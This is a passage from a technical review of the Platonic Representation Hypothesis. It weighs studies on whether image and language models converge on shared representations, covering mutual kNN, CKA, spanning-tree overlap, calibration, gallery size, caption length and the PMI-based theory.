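These results led Gröger and colleagues to propose the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, named after Aristotle's discussion of relations in the *Categories*, which limits the claimed convergence to local neighbourhood relationships. They say that it "refines rather than refutes" the Platonic hypothesis, since convergence on the full geometry would include convergence on neighbours. That seems a fair description of the evidence, because Huh and colleagues relied mainly on mutual kNN, but the Platonic hypothesis claims much more than convergence on neighbours, and the new hypothesis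 leaves that part out.

Another part of the hypothesis is that models share which inputs are close together but not how close they are. To test this, Gröger and colleagues used CKA with a very narrow Gaussian kernel, which gives weight only to inputs that are extremely close together. Raw scores were near 1, but for most pairs of models they were no higher than chance. However, such a narrow kernel makes nearly every off-diagonal entry of the kernel matrix close to zero. This leaves little to compare, so the test could easily miss real similarity in distances.

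### Local or global, neighbours or distances

You and colleagues object that the contrast between mutual kNN and CKA mixes up two questions. Mutual kNN is local and considers only which inputs are related. CKA is global and depends on how similar they are. When one score keeps its trend and the other loses it, we can't tell which difference is responsible. They therefore built a score for each combination:

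| | Which inputs are related | How far apart they are |
|---|---|---|
| Local | Mutual kNN | Mutual kNN, weighted by agreement on distance |
| Global | Spanning-tree overlap | Spanning-tree overlap, weighted by agreement on distance |

A minimum spanning tree connects all n inputs with n − 1 links of the smallest possible total length. An algorithm can build one by going through the pairs from closest to farthest and adding a link whenever it joins two unconnected groups. Spanning-tree overlap is the share of links that two models' trees have in common. For unrelated models it averages 2/n, or about 0.002 with 1,024 inputs.

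In the earlier example with six captioned pictures, both models place the pictures in the same order along a line. The two models' trees are identical, so the overlap is 1, even though mutual kNN is only 0.67.

For the right-hand column, each shared link counts for less when its length differs between the models. If a and b are the two lengths, each divided by the 90th percentile of distances in its own model, the weight is

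w = exp(−|log(a/b)| / τ)

You et al. applied null calibration to all four kinds of score. Agreement on neighbours and on spanning trees generally grew with model capacity. When they reduced τ, which here is the tolerance and not the calibration threshold, agreement weakened and its growth with capacity flattened out at both the local and global scales. They found the same pattern with a different distance measure, and with videos and text.

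Their criticism of the earlier comparison is sound, so the contrast with CKA gives little support to the word "local" in the Aristotelian hypothesis. Their own evidence on distances is harder to interpret. The settings they label tolerant, moderate and strict are τ = 1, 0.01 and 0.0001. If a link is 10% longer in one model, its weight is 0.91 at the tolerant setting but less than 0.0001 at the moderate one. At the strict setting, even a 1% difference reduces the weight to almost zero. The moderate and strict settings therefore push every model's score toward zero, leaving little room for a trend to appear. The flattening shows that models do not agree on distances to within a fraction of a percent, but few people would have expected them to. It is weaker evidence about whether they are converging on rough distances.

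### Ordering the tests by strength

Shi and colleagues argue that these studies disagree partly because they ask for different amounts of agreement. They call one test stronger than another if every pair of models that passes the first also passes the second. For exact agreement, the main tests run from strongest to weakest as follows:

- all distances are the same;
- all distances are the same after rescaling, which guarantees a CKA of 1;
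- all pairs of inputs have the same order from closest to farthest;
- each input ranks the other inputs in the same order;
- each input has the same k nearest neighbours.

Agreement on the spanning tree follows from the third test, but not from the fourth or fifth. For example, suppose four points are at the corners of a rectangle 2 units wide and 1 unit high. Moving the bottom right corner 0.1 units to the right or left doesn't change the order of the other three corners by distance from any corner. But the tree needs only one of the two long sides, and it uses the top one if the corner moves right and the bottom one if it moves left. The six-picture example has matching trees but different neighbours, so agreement on the tree doesn't imply agreement on neighbours either.

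In this ordering, the Platonic hypothesis claims the strongest kind of similarity, but its main evidence comes from one of the weakest tests. The ordering does not always hold for real scores, because they measure approximate agreement. Two very wide, unrelated representations can have a raw CKA near 1 and a mutual kNN at chance, so a high score on CKA, the supposedly stronger test, does not guarantee a high score on mutual kNN.

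Two models could share neighbours but have different distances if they ranked all pairs of inputs in the same order by distance and stretched large distances by different amounts. Shi and colleagues checked this on 136 pairs of image and language models. They allowed for differences in scale and a constant offset, then fitted the best curve that preserves the order of distances. The curve explained only about 0.1% or less of the typical disagreement. At the layers they tested, the models therefore differ in which pairs of inputs are closer, and not just in the units of distance.

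### When calibration reverses a trend

Shi and colleagues also question the calibration. The threshold depends mostly on the layer pair with the highest chance level, which may not be the pair with the highest real score. If the chance level rises faster with model size than the score does, calibration can turn an upward trend into a downward one.

They tested this on four families of language models, comparing each with the same 17 image models. The numbers below are rank correlations between the score and the language model's size, averaged over the image models. A value of 1 means the score rises with every increase in size.

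| Family | CKA, best layers, raw | CKA, best layers, calibrated | CKA, middle layers, calibrated | CKA, last layers, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.80 |

When the researchers searched for the best layers, calibration removed or reversed the upward trend in CKA in three of the four families. When they fixed the layers in advance, calibrated CKA still rose with size in all four. Calibration hardly changed the trends in mutual kNN, as expected, because that score's chance level is the same for every model.

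The problem in BLOOMZ is largely that the highest chance level usually came from the first two layers of the language model, while most of the highest real scores came from near its end. After Shi and colleagues subtracted the average chance score, leaving out the first half of the language model's layers brought the trend back to 0.89.

That remedy does not work for LLaMA-1, where the highest chance levels and the highest real scores both come from late layers. From the 7-billion to the 30-billion-parameter model, the threshold rose by 0.033 and the raw score by only 0.014. Calibrating each layer pair separately before taking the maximum also gave a trend of −0.88, although the researchers had predicted it would preserve the upward trend. Unbiased CKA, which needs no correction for chance, also fell with size (a trend of −0.38). So the reversal in this family does not look like just an artefact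 of calibration. Agreement beyond chance may really have shrunk at the best-matching layers, while it grew at the middle and last layers.

The evidence is weak in places. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA have only three sizes each, too few for any trend to be statistically significant at the usual level. Shi and colleagues predicted that calibration would lower the trend for Pythia by at least 0.10, but it did not.

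The two groups' results still conflict on unbiased CKA. Its chance level is zero, so calibration should barely affect its trend, and Shi and colleagues found changes of at most 0.06. Yet in the 204 pairs, Gröger and colleagues found that calibration lowered its correlation with capability from 0.65 to −0.01. They pooled models from different families and used ordinary correlation, but it isn't obvious why that would make such a large difference.

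It is not yet settled whether similarity, as measured by CKA, grows with model size. Gröger and colleagues show that raw CKA is poor evidence for this growth, but they do not show that the growth is absent from every part of the network.

### How global are the shared trees?

Spanning trees were the main evidence that models converge on global relations. But every tree links each input to its nearest neighbour, because that is the shortest way to connect the input to anything else. Using 2,047 inputs and 136 pairs of models, Shi and colleagues found that typically about 88% of the links shared by two models' trees were nearest-neighbour links. Spanning-tree overlap therefore mostly measures the same thing as mutual kNN with k = 1.

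The 88% figure is only slightly above the baseline. Nearest-neighbour links make up 84% to 85% of each tree, so a random selection of links would give nearly the same result. The figure therefore reflects how spanning trees are built more than what the models share.

The remaining links, which the researchers call bridges, are a better test of global structure. At the middle layers, 93% of model pairs shared more bridges than expected by chance, and at the last layers every pair did. But pairs shared only about 5 bridges on average at the middle layers and 11 at the last layers. Across the BLOOMZ models, bridge overlap did not grow with size at the middle layers. At the last layers the trend was 0.57, which was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

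The models share some relations beyond nearest neighbours, as You and colleagues claim. It is unclear whether larger models share more of these relations, partly because there are so few bridges to count.

### A choice that calibration cannot settle

The trend towards agreement on neighbours holds up best in these disputes, but it also depends on how researchers prepare the activations. Huh and colleagues cap unusually large activations so that a few neurons don't dominate the distances, then scale every activation vector to the same length. Both later groups do the same.

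Shi and colleagues also measured similarity without the cap, which limits the influence of a few extreme neurons. At the middle layers of the BLOOMZ models, removing the cap changed the size trend from 0.84 to −0.92 for mutual kNN and from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA. Larger models then agreed less with image models instead of more, although both treatments are standard. This result covers only one model family at one depth, and there are good reasons to limit the influence of extreme neurons. But null calibration cannot show which treatment is right, because it corrects only for agreement that would arise by chance. It also doesn't make scores from galleries of different sizes comparable, and most of the evidence so far comes from about a thousand pictures and their captions.

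## Does the agreement between vision and language models hold with more data and newer models?

In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) repeated the caption experiment with up to 15 million image-caption pairs instead of 1,024, and with 36 more language models, most of them newer. Alexei Efros, one of the four researchers, had already objected that Wikipedia's captions match their pictures unusually well. The researchers conclude that image and language models share broad categories but organise the details differently.

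### Why a small gallery makes models look alike

Suppose a gallery of captioned pictures contains a side view of a red hatchback, one other car, and a thousand pictures of churches, footballers and birds. The other car will be the hatchback's nearest neighbour in both an image model and a language model, because nothing else is close. If ten thousand cars are added, the nearest neighbour in the image model may be a different car photographed from the same angle, while in the language model it may be a caption that names the same make of car, whatever the angle. Each new neighbour is a better match than the old one, but the two models no longer agree. The models already differed before the cars were added, but the small gallery had no pictures that could reveal it.

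The original gallery is sparse in this sense. Koepke and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each picture and its nearest neighbour, which is 1 when two activation vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In DINOv2, the average rose from 0.80 with 1,024 pictures to 0.91 with a million. For captions in the language model OpenLLaMA, it rose from 0.50 to 0.76.

### From a thousand pairs to 15 million

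The researchers kept the original 1,024 pairs as queries and enlarged only the gallery in which they looked for neighbours. They used a million English pairs from Wikipedia and 15 million from LAION, a collection of captioned images from the web. They first removed near-identical images and repeated captions, which would have produced easy matches. The scores for DINOv2 and the 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA fell sharply:

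| Gallery | Mutual kNN, k = 1 | Mutual kNN, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 pairs | 0.058 | 0.135 |
| 15 million pairs | 0.001 | 0.008 |

At k = 10, a picture and its caption shared 1.35 neighbours on average in the small gallery. In the large one they shared 0.08, or about one neighbour for every 12 queries. That is still far above the chance score of less than one in a million. But identical representations would share all their neighbours in a gallery of any size, so beating chance shows only partial agreement. Most of the nearest-neighbour matches that remained in the large galleries were near-duplicates that the filtering had missed.

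Agreement between models of the same modality fell much less. At k = 1, the score for two sizes of OpenLLaMA stayed between 0.59 and 0.62 as the Wikipedia gallery grew to a million, and the score for two sizes of DINOv2 stayed between 0.35 and 0.45. These figures are comparable to the k = 1 column of the table. They somewhat overstate the agreement within a modality, because two sizes of one model share most of their training. DINOv2 and CLIP, which don't share most of their training, agreed less. Still, no same-modality score fell by more than about half, while the score between image and language models fell by a factor of about fifty.

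The drop remained when the researchers searched again for the best layers at each gallery size, so it did not depend on the choice of layers. It also remained after null calibration, and with larger models and models from other families. New captions averaging 478 words raised the scores, but the scores still fell as the gallery grew. Even CLIP, whose training matches pictures with captions, showed the same pattern when paired with OpenLLaMA. Video and audio models also showed it in smaller tests, with galleries of up to 100,000 items.

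If k grows with the gallery, however, the score stays roughly constant, as it does with k set to 1% of the gallery (10,000 neighbours out of a million). At k = 10 in the million-pair gallery, better language models no longer agree more with DINOv2, but at k = 10,000 they do. The trend that Huh and colleagues reported therefore concerns agreement about the nearest 1% of pictures.

This also affects the Aristotelian hypothesis, which is based on neighbour scores from galleries of about the same size. Ten neighbours are the nearest 1% of such a gallery, and in a varied collection they may share little more than a broad category, such as vehicles or buildings. Koepke and colleagues argue that the "local" agreement that survived null calibration and the "global" agreement that did not both reflect the same coarse overlap.

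### A larger gallery is a finer test

Shi and colleagues reply that the collapse comes at least partly from a change of scale. As the gallery grows, a picture's ten nearest neighbours lie closer to it, so the score depends on smaller differences in distance.

Their "crossing law" makes this precise. For one picture, take its k nearest neighbours in model A, and choose any distance threshold in model B. Let X be the number of these neighbours beyond the threshold in B, and Y the number of other inputs within it. The number of neighbours that differ between the two models always lies between X and Y. For example, if k = 10 and X and Y are both 7, exactly ten inputs lie within B's threshold. Three of them are neighbours in A, so the overlap is 0.3.

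If the gallery consists of independent random draws, there is a threshold at which X and Y have the same expected value, κ. The expected number of replaced neighbours then differs from κ by at most √(κ/2), which gives

expected overlap ≈ 1 − κ/k

Neighbour overlap thus depends on how often an input falls inside the neighbourhood in one model but outside it in the other. The ratio of k to the gallery size n determines where the neighbourhood's boundary lies.

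The law does not imply that overlap must fall as the gallery grows. Shi and colleagues conjecture that, at a fixed k, overlap approaches 1 if the two models differ only by a local rescaling of distances, and 0 if one model separates inputs that the other places arbitrarily close together. For other smooth representations, it should level off in between. Their argument is heuristic, not a proof.

The researchers measured the actual rates on COCO, a collection of captioned everyday photographs, with galleries of 256 to 16,384 images. At k = 10, the median score for image and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. Scores typically fell by about a third each time the gallery doubled, compared with 14% for two image models and less than 1% for two language models that differed only in their random seed. Scores for unrelated models would fall by half. When the researchers held k/n constant,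 the median scores for k = 10 and k = 100 were within 4% of each other. They had also planned to test whether the crossing law predicts scores on new data, but they could not estimate the quantities it requires well enough and never ran the test.

The two groups agree on most of the facts. Koepke and colleagues themselves describe a fixed k in a growing gallery as an increasingly fine-grained measure. Shi and colleagues are right that 0.135 and 0.008 are not measures of the same thing, so the second number doesn't refute the first. But scale alone doesn't explain the fall, because under Shi and colleagues' own law, overlap falls only if the models disagree more about small distances than about large ones. That difference is much greater between image and language models than between models of the same modality.

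Koepke and colleagues can therefore still claim that image and language models do not share fine neighbourhoods, and Huh and colleagues that the models share broad ones and that, in their original set, the better language models shared more of them. The larger claim, that networks converge on one complete model of reality, also requires agreement at the fine scale, and the evidence is against that agreement. Isola and his co-authors do not appear to have published a reply, although Koepke and colleagues thank him for discussing their disagreements openly.

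### Several captions for one picture

The caption experiment pairs every picture with exactly one caption. In real collections, one picture can have many correct captions, and one caption can fit many pictures. In the English Wikipedia data, 24.6% of images had more than one caption, and the caption "Town hall" appeared 2,361 times.

Koepke and colleagues measured the agreement between vision and language models on one dataset with 12 generated images for each caption and another with 11 generated captions for each image. Mutual kNN at k = 10 fell from 0.119 to 0.012 as they added images, and from 0.110 to 0.008 as they added captions. The score also fell on real Wikipedia pairs, with up to five images per caption or five captions per image.

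For example, if 12 pictures all have the caption "a dog on a beach", the nearest neighbours of each picture in the vision model are mostly the other 11. The language model has only one representation of that caption, so the caption's nearest neighbours are captions of other scenes. The two lists will hardly overlap, even if the models agree perfectly about which scenes are alike.

RSA and linear CKA, computed from the same activations, barely changed as the researchers added images. CKA, for example, stayed between 0.63 and 0.66. They conclude that the decline shows a limitation of the score and should not count as evidence against convergence. The same mechanism may also explain part of the fall in the 15-million-pair gallery, because deduplication removed identical captions but left many that say nearly the same thing in different words.

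### Newer language models

If agreement keeps growing with capability, newer language models should continue the line that the older ones set. Koepke and colleagues fitted a straight line to the 19 language models that Huh and colleagues had used, predicting each model's agreement with DINOv2 from its benchmark score. They then applied the line to the 36 further models, which included versions of Qwen3, Gemma 3 and GPT-OSS. They used the original 1,024 pairs with k = 10, and measured the quality of the predictions by

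R² = 1 − Σ(aᵢ − âᵢ)² / Σ(aᵢ − ā)²

Here aᵢ is the actual agreement of model i, âᵢ is the line's prediction, and ā is the average agreement of the new models. A value of 1 means the line's predictions are perfect, 0 means they are no better than guessing ā every time, and a negative value means they are worse. At −1.75, the line's squared errors add up to 2.75 times those from guessing ā.

| Benchmark | What it tests | R², original 19 models | R², 36 further models |
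|---|---|---|---|
| Wikitext | Predicting text | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| HellaSwag | Common sense | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| ARC Challenge | Science questions | 0.70 | −0.58 |
| MMLU | General knowledge | 0.43 | −0.66 |
| LogiQA2 | Logic | 0.43 | −1.41 |
| GSM8K | Math problems | 0.34 | −1.75 |

The trend partly continues on the two benchmarks closest to what language models learn in training. It does not hold on the other four, though the original line already fit GSM8K poorly.

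Even the partial continuation depends on how the models are grouped and how agreement is measured. When the researchers separated 25 recent models with only basic training from 20 with additional training, such as learning to follow instructions, R² was negative for both groups on all six benchmarks, meaning the line predicted worse than each group's average. For the basic models, it was −0.27 on Wikitext and −0.23 on HellaSwag. This may partly result from how R² is calculated, because the models within each group may differ less from one another, which makes the group's average harder to beat. With calibrated RSA and CKA in place of mutual kNN, the line failed on all six benchmarks even when the models were not split.

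The agreement scores suggest a plateau. On the four reasoning and knowledge benchmarks, models that beat Llama 3 70B, the strongest of the original 19, do not agree more with DINOv2. Smoothed curves for RSA and CKA also flatten over the range of the newer models. The negative R² alone does not prove that agreement has stopped growing, because the old line could also predict the new models badly if they followed an equally steep but somewhat lower line.

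A plateau could also have other causes. Koepke and colleagues improved only the language models and compared each one with four sizes of the image model DINOv2. If an image model captures only some of what a caption describes, that limits how closely any language model can agree with it. The Platonic hypothesis makes a prediction about what happens when both kinds of model improve, which they leave for future work.

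The Wikipedia captions may also be too short to show what a newer model can do. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) reports that the trend continues for newer language models on datasets with sufficiently informative captions, which may well be compatible with the plateau on Wikipedia. It also reports that image and language models trained separately can agree with each other as much as models trained to match pictures with text, but far less than two image models or two language models do.

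The training method may also matter. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) describes a text encoder with 109 million parameters that agrees with vision models more than language models 660 times its size do. The encoder learns to treat certain pairs of inputs as views of the same thing, whereas ordinary language models learn to predict the next token. If other groups confirm the result, a plateau among ordinary language models would be weak evidence that text itself limits the agreement.

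### How far longer captions help

Huh and colleagues expected the information shared by a picture and its caption, and the capacity of each model, to limit how closely two models can agree. They left open whether this limit matters in practice. As a first test, they had a language model summarise very detailed descriptions of photographs into captions of several lengths. Agreement rose with the length of the caption.

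Koepke and colleagues extended the test to longer captions. A version of Google's Gemini described each picture at seven lengths, from a single sentence of under 15 words to at least 1,000 words. On the original 1,024 pictures, RSA between image and language models rose from 0.48 to 0.64 and CKA from 0.66 to 0.82, but the gains stopped at about 250 words. On ImageNet photographs, they stopped between 100 and 250 words. Language models agreed closely with one another at every length, with RSA between 0.92 and 0.99 on the original pictures.

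The 2024 and 2026 results are consistent. Short captions do lower agreement, and Wikipedia's own captions are worse than any that Gemini wrote. Even language models from different families agreed less with each other (0.75) when given Wikipedia's captions. But descriptions of 1,000 words helped no more than descriptions of 250, which suggests that missing information is not the whole problem. Koepke and colleagues infer that the rest of the gap comes from how the models organise information.

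That inference may not hold, because the researchers represent a caption by averaging the activations over all its tokens. Averaging over a thousand words could blur the details that the extra words supply. The close agreement among language models doesn't rule this out, because averaging would blur the same text for all of them. Gemini may also leave out details that image models use, even in a long description.

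### What image and language models have in common

To find where vision and language models still disagree, Koepke and colleagues used ImageNet validation photographs from 1,000 labelled classes, with captions of various lengths. They compared each score with a ceiling, which is how strongly good models of the same modality agree with each other. In RSA, for example, two DINOv2 models reach about 0.95. Image and language models reached 83–92% of the vision ceiling in CKA, but only 51–58% in RSA.

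The two scores differ because CKA gives most weight to the directions along which activations vary most. Linear CKA can be written as

CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢ μⱼ (uᵢ · vⱼ)²

where λᵢ and μⱼ are the variances along the main directions of the two models, scaled so that the squares of each set add up to 1. The vectors uᵢ and vⱼ record where the inputs lie along those directions. A few directions with large variances can therefore dominate the total. Small directions matter more in RSA with rank correlation, because they can decide which of two nearly equal distances is larger.

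The researchers then rebuilt each representation from only its directions of greatest variance and added the others step by step. RSA between DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA peaked at 0.75 with three directions and fell to 0.55 with all of them. Those three directions account for about 30% of the variance in each model but 80% of the weight in CKA, and CKA hardly changed as the others were added. In tests of 12 language models, on both single images and class averages, RSA peaked at three directions in 23 of 24 cases.

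The smaller directions also contain real structure. In each model, the order of distances based on the first three directions has a correlation of about 0.7 with the full order, and the correlation rises as more directions are added. Adding the smaller directions barely reduced agreement between two image models or between two language models. Models of one modality therefore share a good deal of structure that models of the other modality lack or arrange differently.

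Koepke and colleagues describe this as agreement about categories and disagreement within them, so both kinds of model would separate dogs from buses but arrange the dogs differently. Their figures fit this description only loosely. Within classes, RSA between image and language models reaches 77–85% of the vision ceiling. Between class averages, it is 0.79, which is 84% of the 0.94 for the two image models that agree least. Both percentages are well above the 51–58% for all images together. More than 99.9% of all pairs join images from different classes, so the low overall figure must come mainly from those pairs, such as whether one particular dog is closer to this bus or to that church. The evidence that the models share a few broad directions is stronger than the evidence that they agree about categories but not about the images within them.

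### Which pictures models agree about

An average score also hides large differences between pictures. In *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion*, Hosseini, Cheung and colleagues (2026) measured these differences on the original 1,024 pairs. Brian Cheung also co-authored the Platonic hypothesis paper.

They rotated the representations of four large image models to fit a common average as closely as possible, then measured how far the models' representations of each picture lay from that average. A small distance means that the image models represent the picture in much the same way relative to the other pictures. They then selected sets of pictures with low, high and random distances, and used CKNNA with ten neighbours to compare the image models with 12 language models on each set.

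The image models agreed more with the language models on pictures where they also agreed with each other, up to twice as much in some comparisons. Removing the quarter of pictures on which the image models disagreed most raised the score for every pair of models, and removing the quarter on which they disagreed least lowered it. The pattern wasn't specific to one image model, since disagreement among any three modestly predicted how far the fourth would lie from their average (correlations between 0.21 and 0.43).

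One possible explanation is that some pictures have an obvious subject that any good model will pick out and any caption will mention, while others can be interpreted in several ways. This is still a guess, because Hosseini and colleagues have not yet identified what the high-agreement pictures have in common. Also, two of their four image models are versions of CLIP, which was trained with captions, so the common average may already lean towards pictures that are easy to describe in words.

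## Why would different networks learn the same representation?

Image models and language models group items into similar broad neighbourhoods more often than expected by chance, although most were not trained to match each other. Huh and colleagues propose three pressures that could explain this: harder training leaves fewer workable representations, larger networks come closer to the best one, and networks tend towards simple solutions. Other researchers have since worked out what training does and does not force two simplified networks to share.

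### Three pressures

Huh and colleagues' multitask scaling hypothesis is that the more tasks a network must do, the fewer representations are good enough for all of them. A network that only has to tell dogs from buses can rely on fur, on wheels, or on the road in the background. If it must also name the breed, count the legs and judge the distance, most of these shortcuts stop working. Cao and Yamins had earlier called this idea, that harder goals have fewer solutions, the contravariance principle. More training data narrows the options in the same way, and Huh and colleagues count predicting the next word in varied text as many tasks in one.

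The 78 image models fit this hypothesis, since those that solved more tasks had more similar representations. But a small set of solutions can contain very different representations. Shi and colleagues point out that a final linear layer can undo any invertible linear change to the representation, so the outputs stay the same.

More tasks add outputs to that layer but don't limit V. In the earlier example with dogs and buses, stretching the indoor-outdoor axis changed every picture's nearest neighbour but would not hurt performance on any task. Tasks can therefore determine what information a representation must contain, but something else has to determine which inputs lie close together.

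According to the capacity hypothesis, larger networks are more likely to learn the same representation. Suppose one representation is best for a given objective. A small network may be unable to express it, and two small networks with different designs will settle on different approximations. Two large networks can both come close to the best representation, and therefore to each other.

In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) trained twenty networks at each of five widths, from 16 to 256 neurons per layer, to classify points on a plane by their angle, and kept those with over 90% accuracy. The wider networks had more similar representations and varied less from run to run. Only the width and the random seed changed within each task, so this is cleaner evidence than a comparison of downloaded models, though the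 networks are tiny. The hypothesis also assumes a single best representation, but every choice of V gives an equally good one.

Huh and colleagues note that two networks can give the same answers on their training data but compute them differently. A network with billions of weights could learn a needlessly complicated solution. Their simplicity bias hypothesis is that training favours simple solutions, more strongly in bigger networks. Some of this bias comes from deliberate measures such as weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each step, and some from the training process itself.

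*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) provides independent support for a bias toward simplicity. It analyses how training on one example changes a network's predictions on others, and finds that networks learn simpler, more structured patterns faster. To explain convergence, however, the bias must also grow with network size, and the same patterns must be simple for different networks, which may not hold across data types because a pattern that is simple in text could be complicated in pixels.

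### Shared data, designs and tastes

Huh and colleagues acknowledge that models may also learn similar representations because the people who build them make similar choices. Researchers often want systems that reason as people do, which could push models towards human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. Designs that suit the available chips are also more likely to succeed, an effect Hooker called the "hardware lottery" in 2021.

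Several findings fit this explanation. Sixty of the 78 image models were ResNets trained by a contrastive method. Models of familiar materials resembled each other more when they shared a dataset. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026) cites earlier work in which models with similar training objectives agreed more.

Image-only and text-only models share no dataset, but people choose what to photograph and what to write about, so both kinds of data may focus on the same subjects. Huh and colleagues note that robotics has no standard way of representing the state of the world, which they attribute to slow, expensive hardware that limits the training data. But this would be explained equally well if robotics lacked a shared recipe for building models.

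Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, report that Tjandrasuwita and colleagues found no alignment between models trained on completely unrelated data. This rules out the idea that any two well-trained networks will align regardless of their training data. The result doesn't favor the Platonic hypothesis or its rival, because both require the data to have something in common.

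### An idealised world where kernels must match

Huh and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for what the shared representation might be. They imagine a world made of separate events, each of which a camera turns into a picture and a writer turns into a caption. Some events tend to happen close together in time. Let P(x, y) be the probability that a randomly chosen pair of nearby observations is x and y, and P(x) the probability of x by itself. Their pointwise mutual information (PMI) is

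PMI(x, y) = log [P(x, y) / (P(x) P(y))]

It is positive if x and y occur together more often than they would by chance, and negative if they do so less often.

A contrastive learner receives two kinds of pairs. Positive pairs are observations that occurred close together, and negative pairs are observations drawn independently. The learner has to tell them apart using only the inner product of their representations, f(x) · f(y). If a share p of the training pairs is positive, Bayes' rule gives the best possible score:

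log [p P(x, y) / ((1 − p) P(x) P(y))] = PMI(x, y) + log [p / (1 − p)]

The last term is the same for every pair. With enough data and successful training, the kernel therefore equals PMI plus a constant.

InfoNCE, a common variant, trains the learner to pick the one positive partner out of several candidates. The extra term could depend on x here, but swapping x and y changes neither f(x) · f(y) nor PMI, so the term must again be the same for every x. A training constant called the temperature may also rescale the kernel.

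Now suppose that every event has exactly one picture and one caption, and that no two events share either. Two pictures then occur together exactly as often as their captions do. Both modalities have the same table of PMI values, so the image learner and the text learner arrive at the same kernel up to a constant. The constant makes no difference to distances, because it cancels out:

‖f(x) − f(y)‖² = K(x, x) + K(y, y) − 2K(x, y)

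A made-up world has three events: a dog on a beach (a), a dog in a park (b) and a bus in a street (c). Among ordered pairs of neighboring events, aa, bb and cc each have probability 0.2, ab and ba each have probability 0.15, and the four pairs that combine c with a dog each have probability 0.025, for a total of 1. Adding up the pairs with the same first event gives P(a) = P(b) = 0.375 and P(c) = 0.25.

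| Pair | Probability together | Expected by chance | PMI (natural logarithm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, a | 0.2 | 0.141 | 0.35 |
| a, b | 0.15 | 0.141 | 0.06 |
| a, c | 0.025 | 0.094 | −1.32 |
| c, c | 0.2 | 0.063 | 1.16 |

By the distance formula, the two dog events are 0.58 apart in squared distance, and each is 4.16 from the bus.

If the captions use the word "dog" for both a and b, the text learner can't distinguish the two events. The word occurs next to itself with probability 0.7 and has an overall probability of 0.75, so its PMI with itself is log(0.7/0.5625), or 0.22. Its PMI with c is still −1.32. The squared distance between dog and bus hardly changes, from 4.16 to 4.03, but the distance between the two dog events is now zero. The text learner keeps the coarse structure but loses the fine structure, which is roughly the pattern found between image and language models in the larger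 galleries.

Huh and colleagues say that their argument strictly holds only when each view of the world, such as an image or a text, corresponds one-to-one with the underlying reality. Words may not capture what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, and it is hard to photograph "I believe in the freedom of speech". This missing information would help explain why longer captions raised agreement between vision and language models.

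The argument also holds only if both learners define "close together" the same way. Contrastive image models usually treat two altered copies of one photograph as a positive pair, and nothing guarantees that text methods pair sentences in a corresponding way. Inner products must also be able to reproduce the PMI table. Huh and colleagues prove that they can if the probabilities are smooth enough, but concede that this condition is somewhat strict. The three-event world meets the requirement if, for example, 60% of the training pairs are positive.

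Even in this world, the kernels match only if both learners have the right kind of objective. Shi and colleagues compared InfoNCE with the spectral contrastive loss, another formula for learning from the same positive pairs. They proved that in a finite world, under certain balance conditions, the squared distances D of the InfoNCE learner and D′ of the spectral learner approach the relation

D′ = 2(1 − e^(−D/2t))

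where t controls how quickly the chance of occurring together falls with distance. With t = 1, squared distances of 1 and 4 become 0.79 and 1.73. Longer distances stay longer, so the two learners agree on neighbours and spanning trees. But the curve compresses the long distances, and CKA stays below 1 however much data there is.

Simulations confirmed both parts of this result. With up to 268 million training examples, none of 96 pairs of learners ranked all the distances among eight test inputs in the same order, but 94 of the pairs did with 17 billion. The distances themselves still differed after about a trillion examples.

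Differing objectives of this sort can't be the main reason that real models agree on neighbours more than on geometry, because the curves that Shi and colleagues fitted to image and language models explained almost none of the models' disagreement.

### Colours in pictures and in words

Huh and colleagues tested the PMI account on colours. They sampled 300,000 pixel colours that occurred within four pixels of one another in the small photographs of CIFAR-10. They sorted the colours into bins and treated the bins as unrelated labels, so the numerical closeness of two shades could not affect the result. They then computed the PMI of each pair of colours, counting a low PMI as a large distance, and arranged the colours in three dimensions to match these distances as closely as possible.

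For text, they put 20 colour words into short sentences and recorded the representations from two versions of the language model RoBERTa. One had contrastive training on sentences, and the other was trained only to fill in missing words. They used the distances between the words' representations to make two more three-dimensional layouts.

The researchers rotated, shifted, scaled and, if necessary, flipped each layout to fit CIELAB, a standard colour space in which pairs of colours the same distance apart look roughly equally different to the human eye. All three roughly reproduced it. Abdou and colleagues, whose 2021 study inspired the text half of the experiment, had also found that larger language models match human perception better.

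The result from the version of RoBERTa trained only to fill in missing words suggests that the account extends beyond contrastive learners. The image half shows that photographs contain the necessary statistics, but not that image models learn them, because it used pixel counts rather than a trained image model. Colour is also an easy case, because three dimensions are enough to describe it and people choose colour words by looking at colours. It would be much harder to show the same for dogs and buses.

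### What equal outputs guarantee

A language model turns a text x into a representation f(x) and multiplies it by a vector g(y) for each possible next token y. The larger the product, the more probable the token. For any token y and a fixed reference token y₀,

log p(y | x) − log p(y₀ | x) = f(x) · (g(y) − g(y₀))

The left side depends only on the model's predictions. If f(x) has M dimensions, M such equations determine it completely, as long as the vectors g(y) − g(y₀) point in M independent directions. Now take a second model of the same width that gives the same probabilities for every text and token. The left sides match, so the right sides must match too, and solving the equations gives

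f(x) = A f′(x)

where the matrix A is the same for every text. With similar variety in the texts, A is also invertible. This result is called linear identifiability, and Roeder and colleagues applied it to many kinds of networks in 2021, including image classifiers. Nielsen and colleagues note that language models easily meet the condition on variety, since GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and far fewer dimensions.

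Linear identifiability guarantees agreement only for the representation that feeds the output, not for earlier layers. Even there, the representations match only up to a linear map, which can change which inputs are neighbours, so the theorem doesn't guarantee a high mutual kNN. It also applies only to models with the same set of possible outputs, so it doesn't cover the comparison between an image model and a language model.

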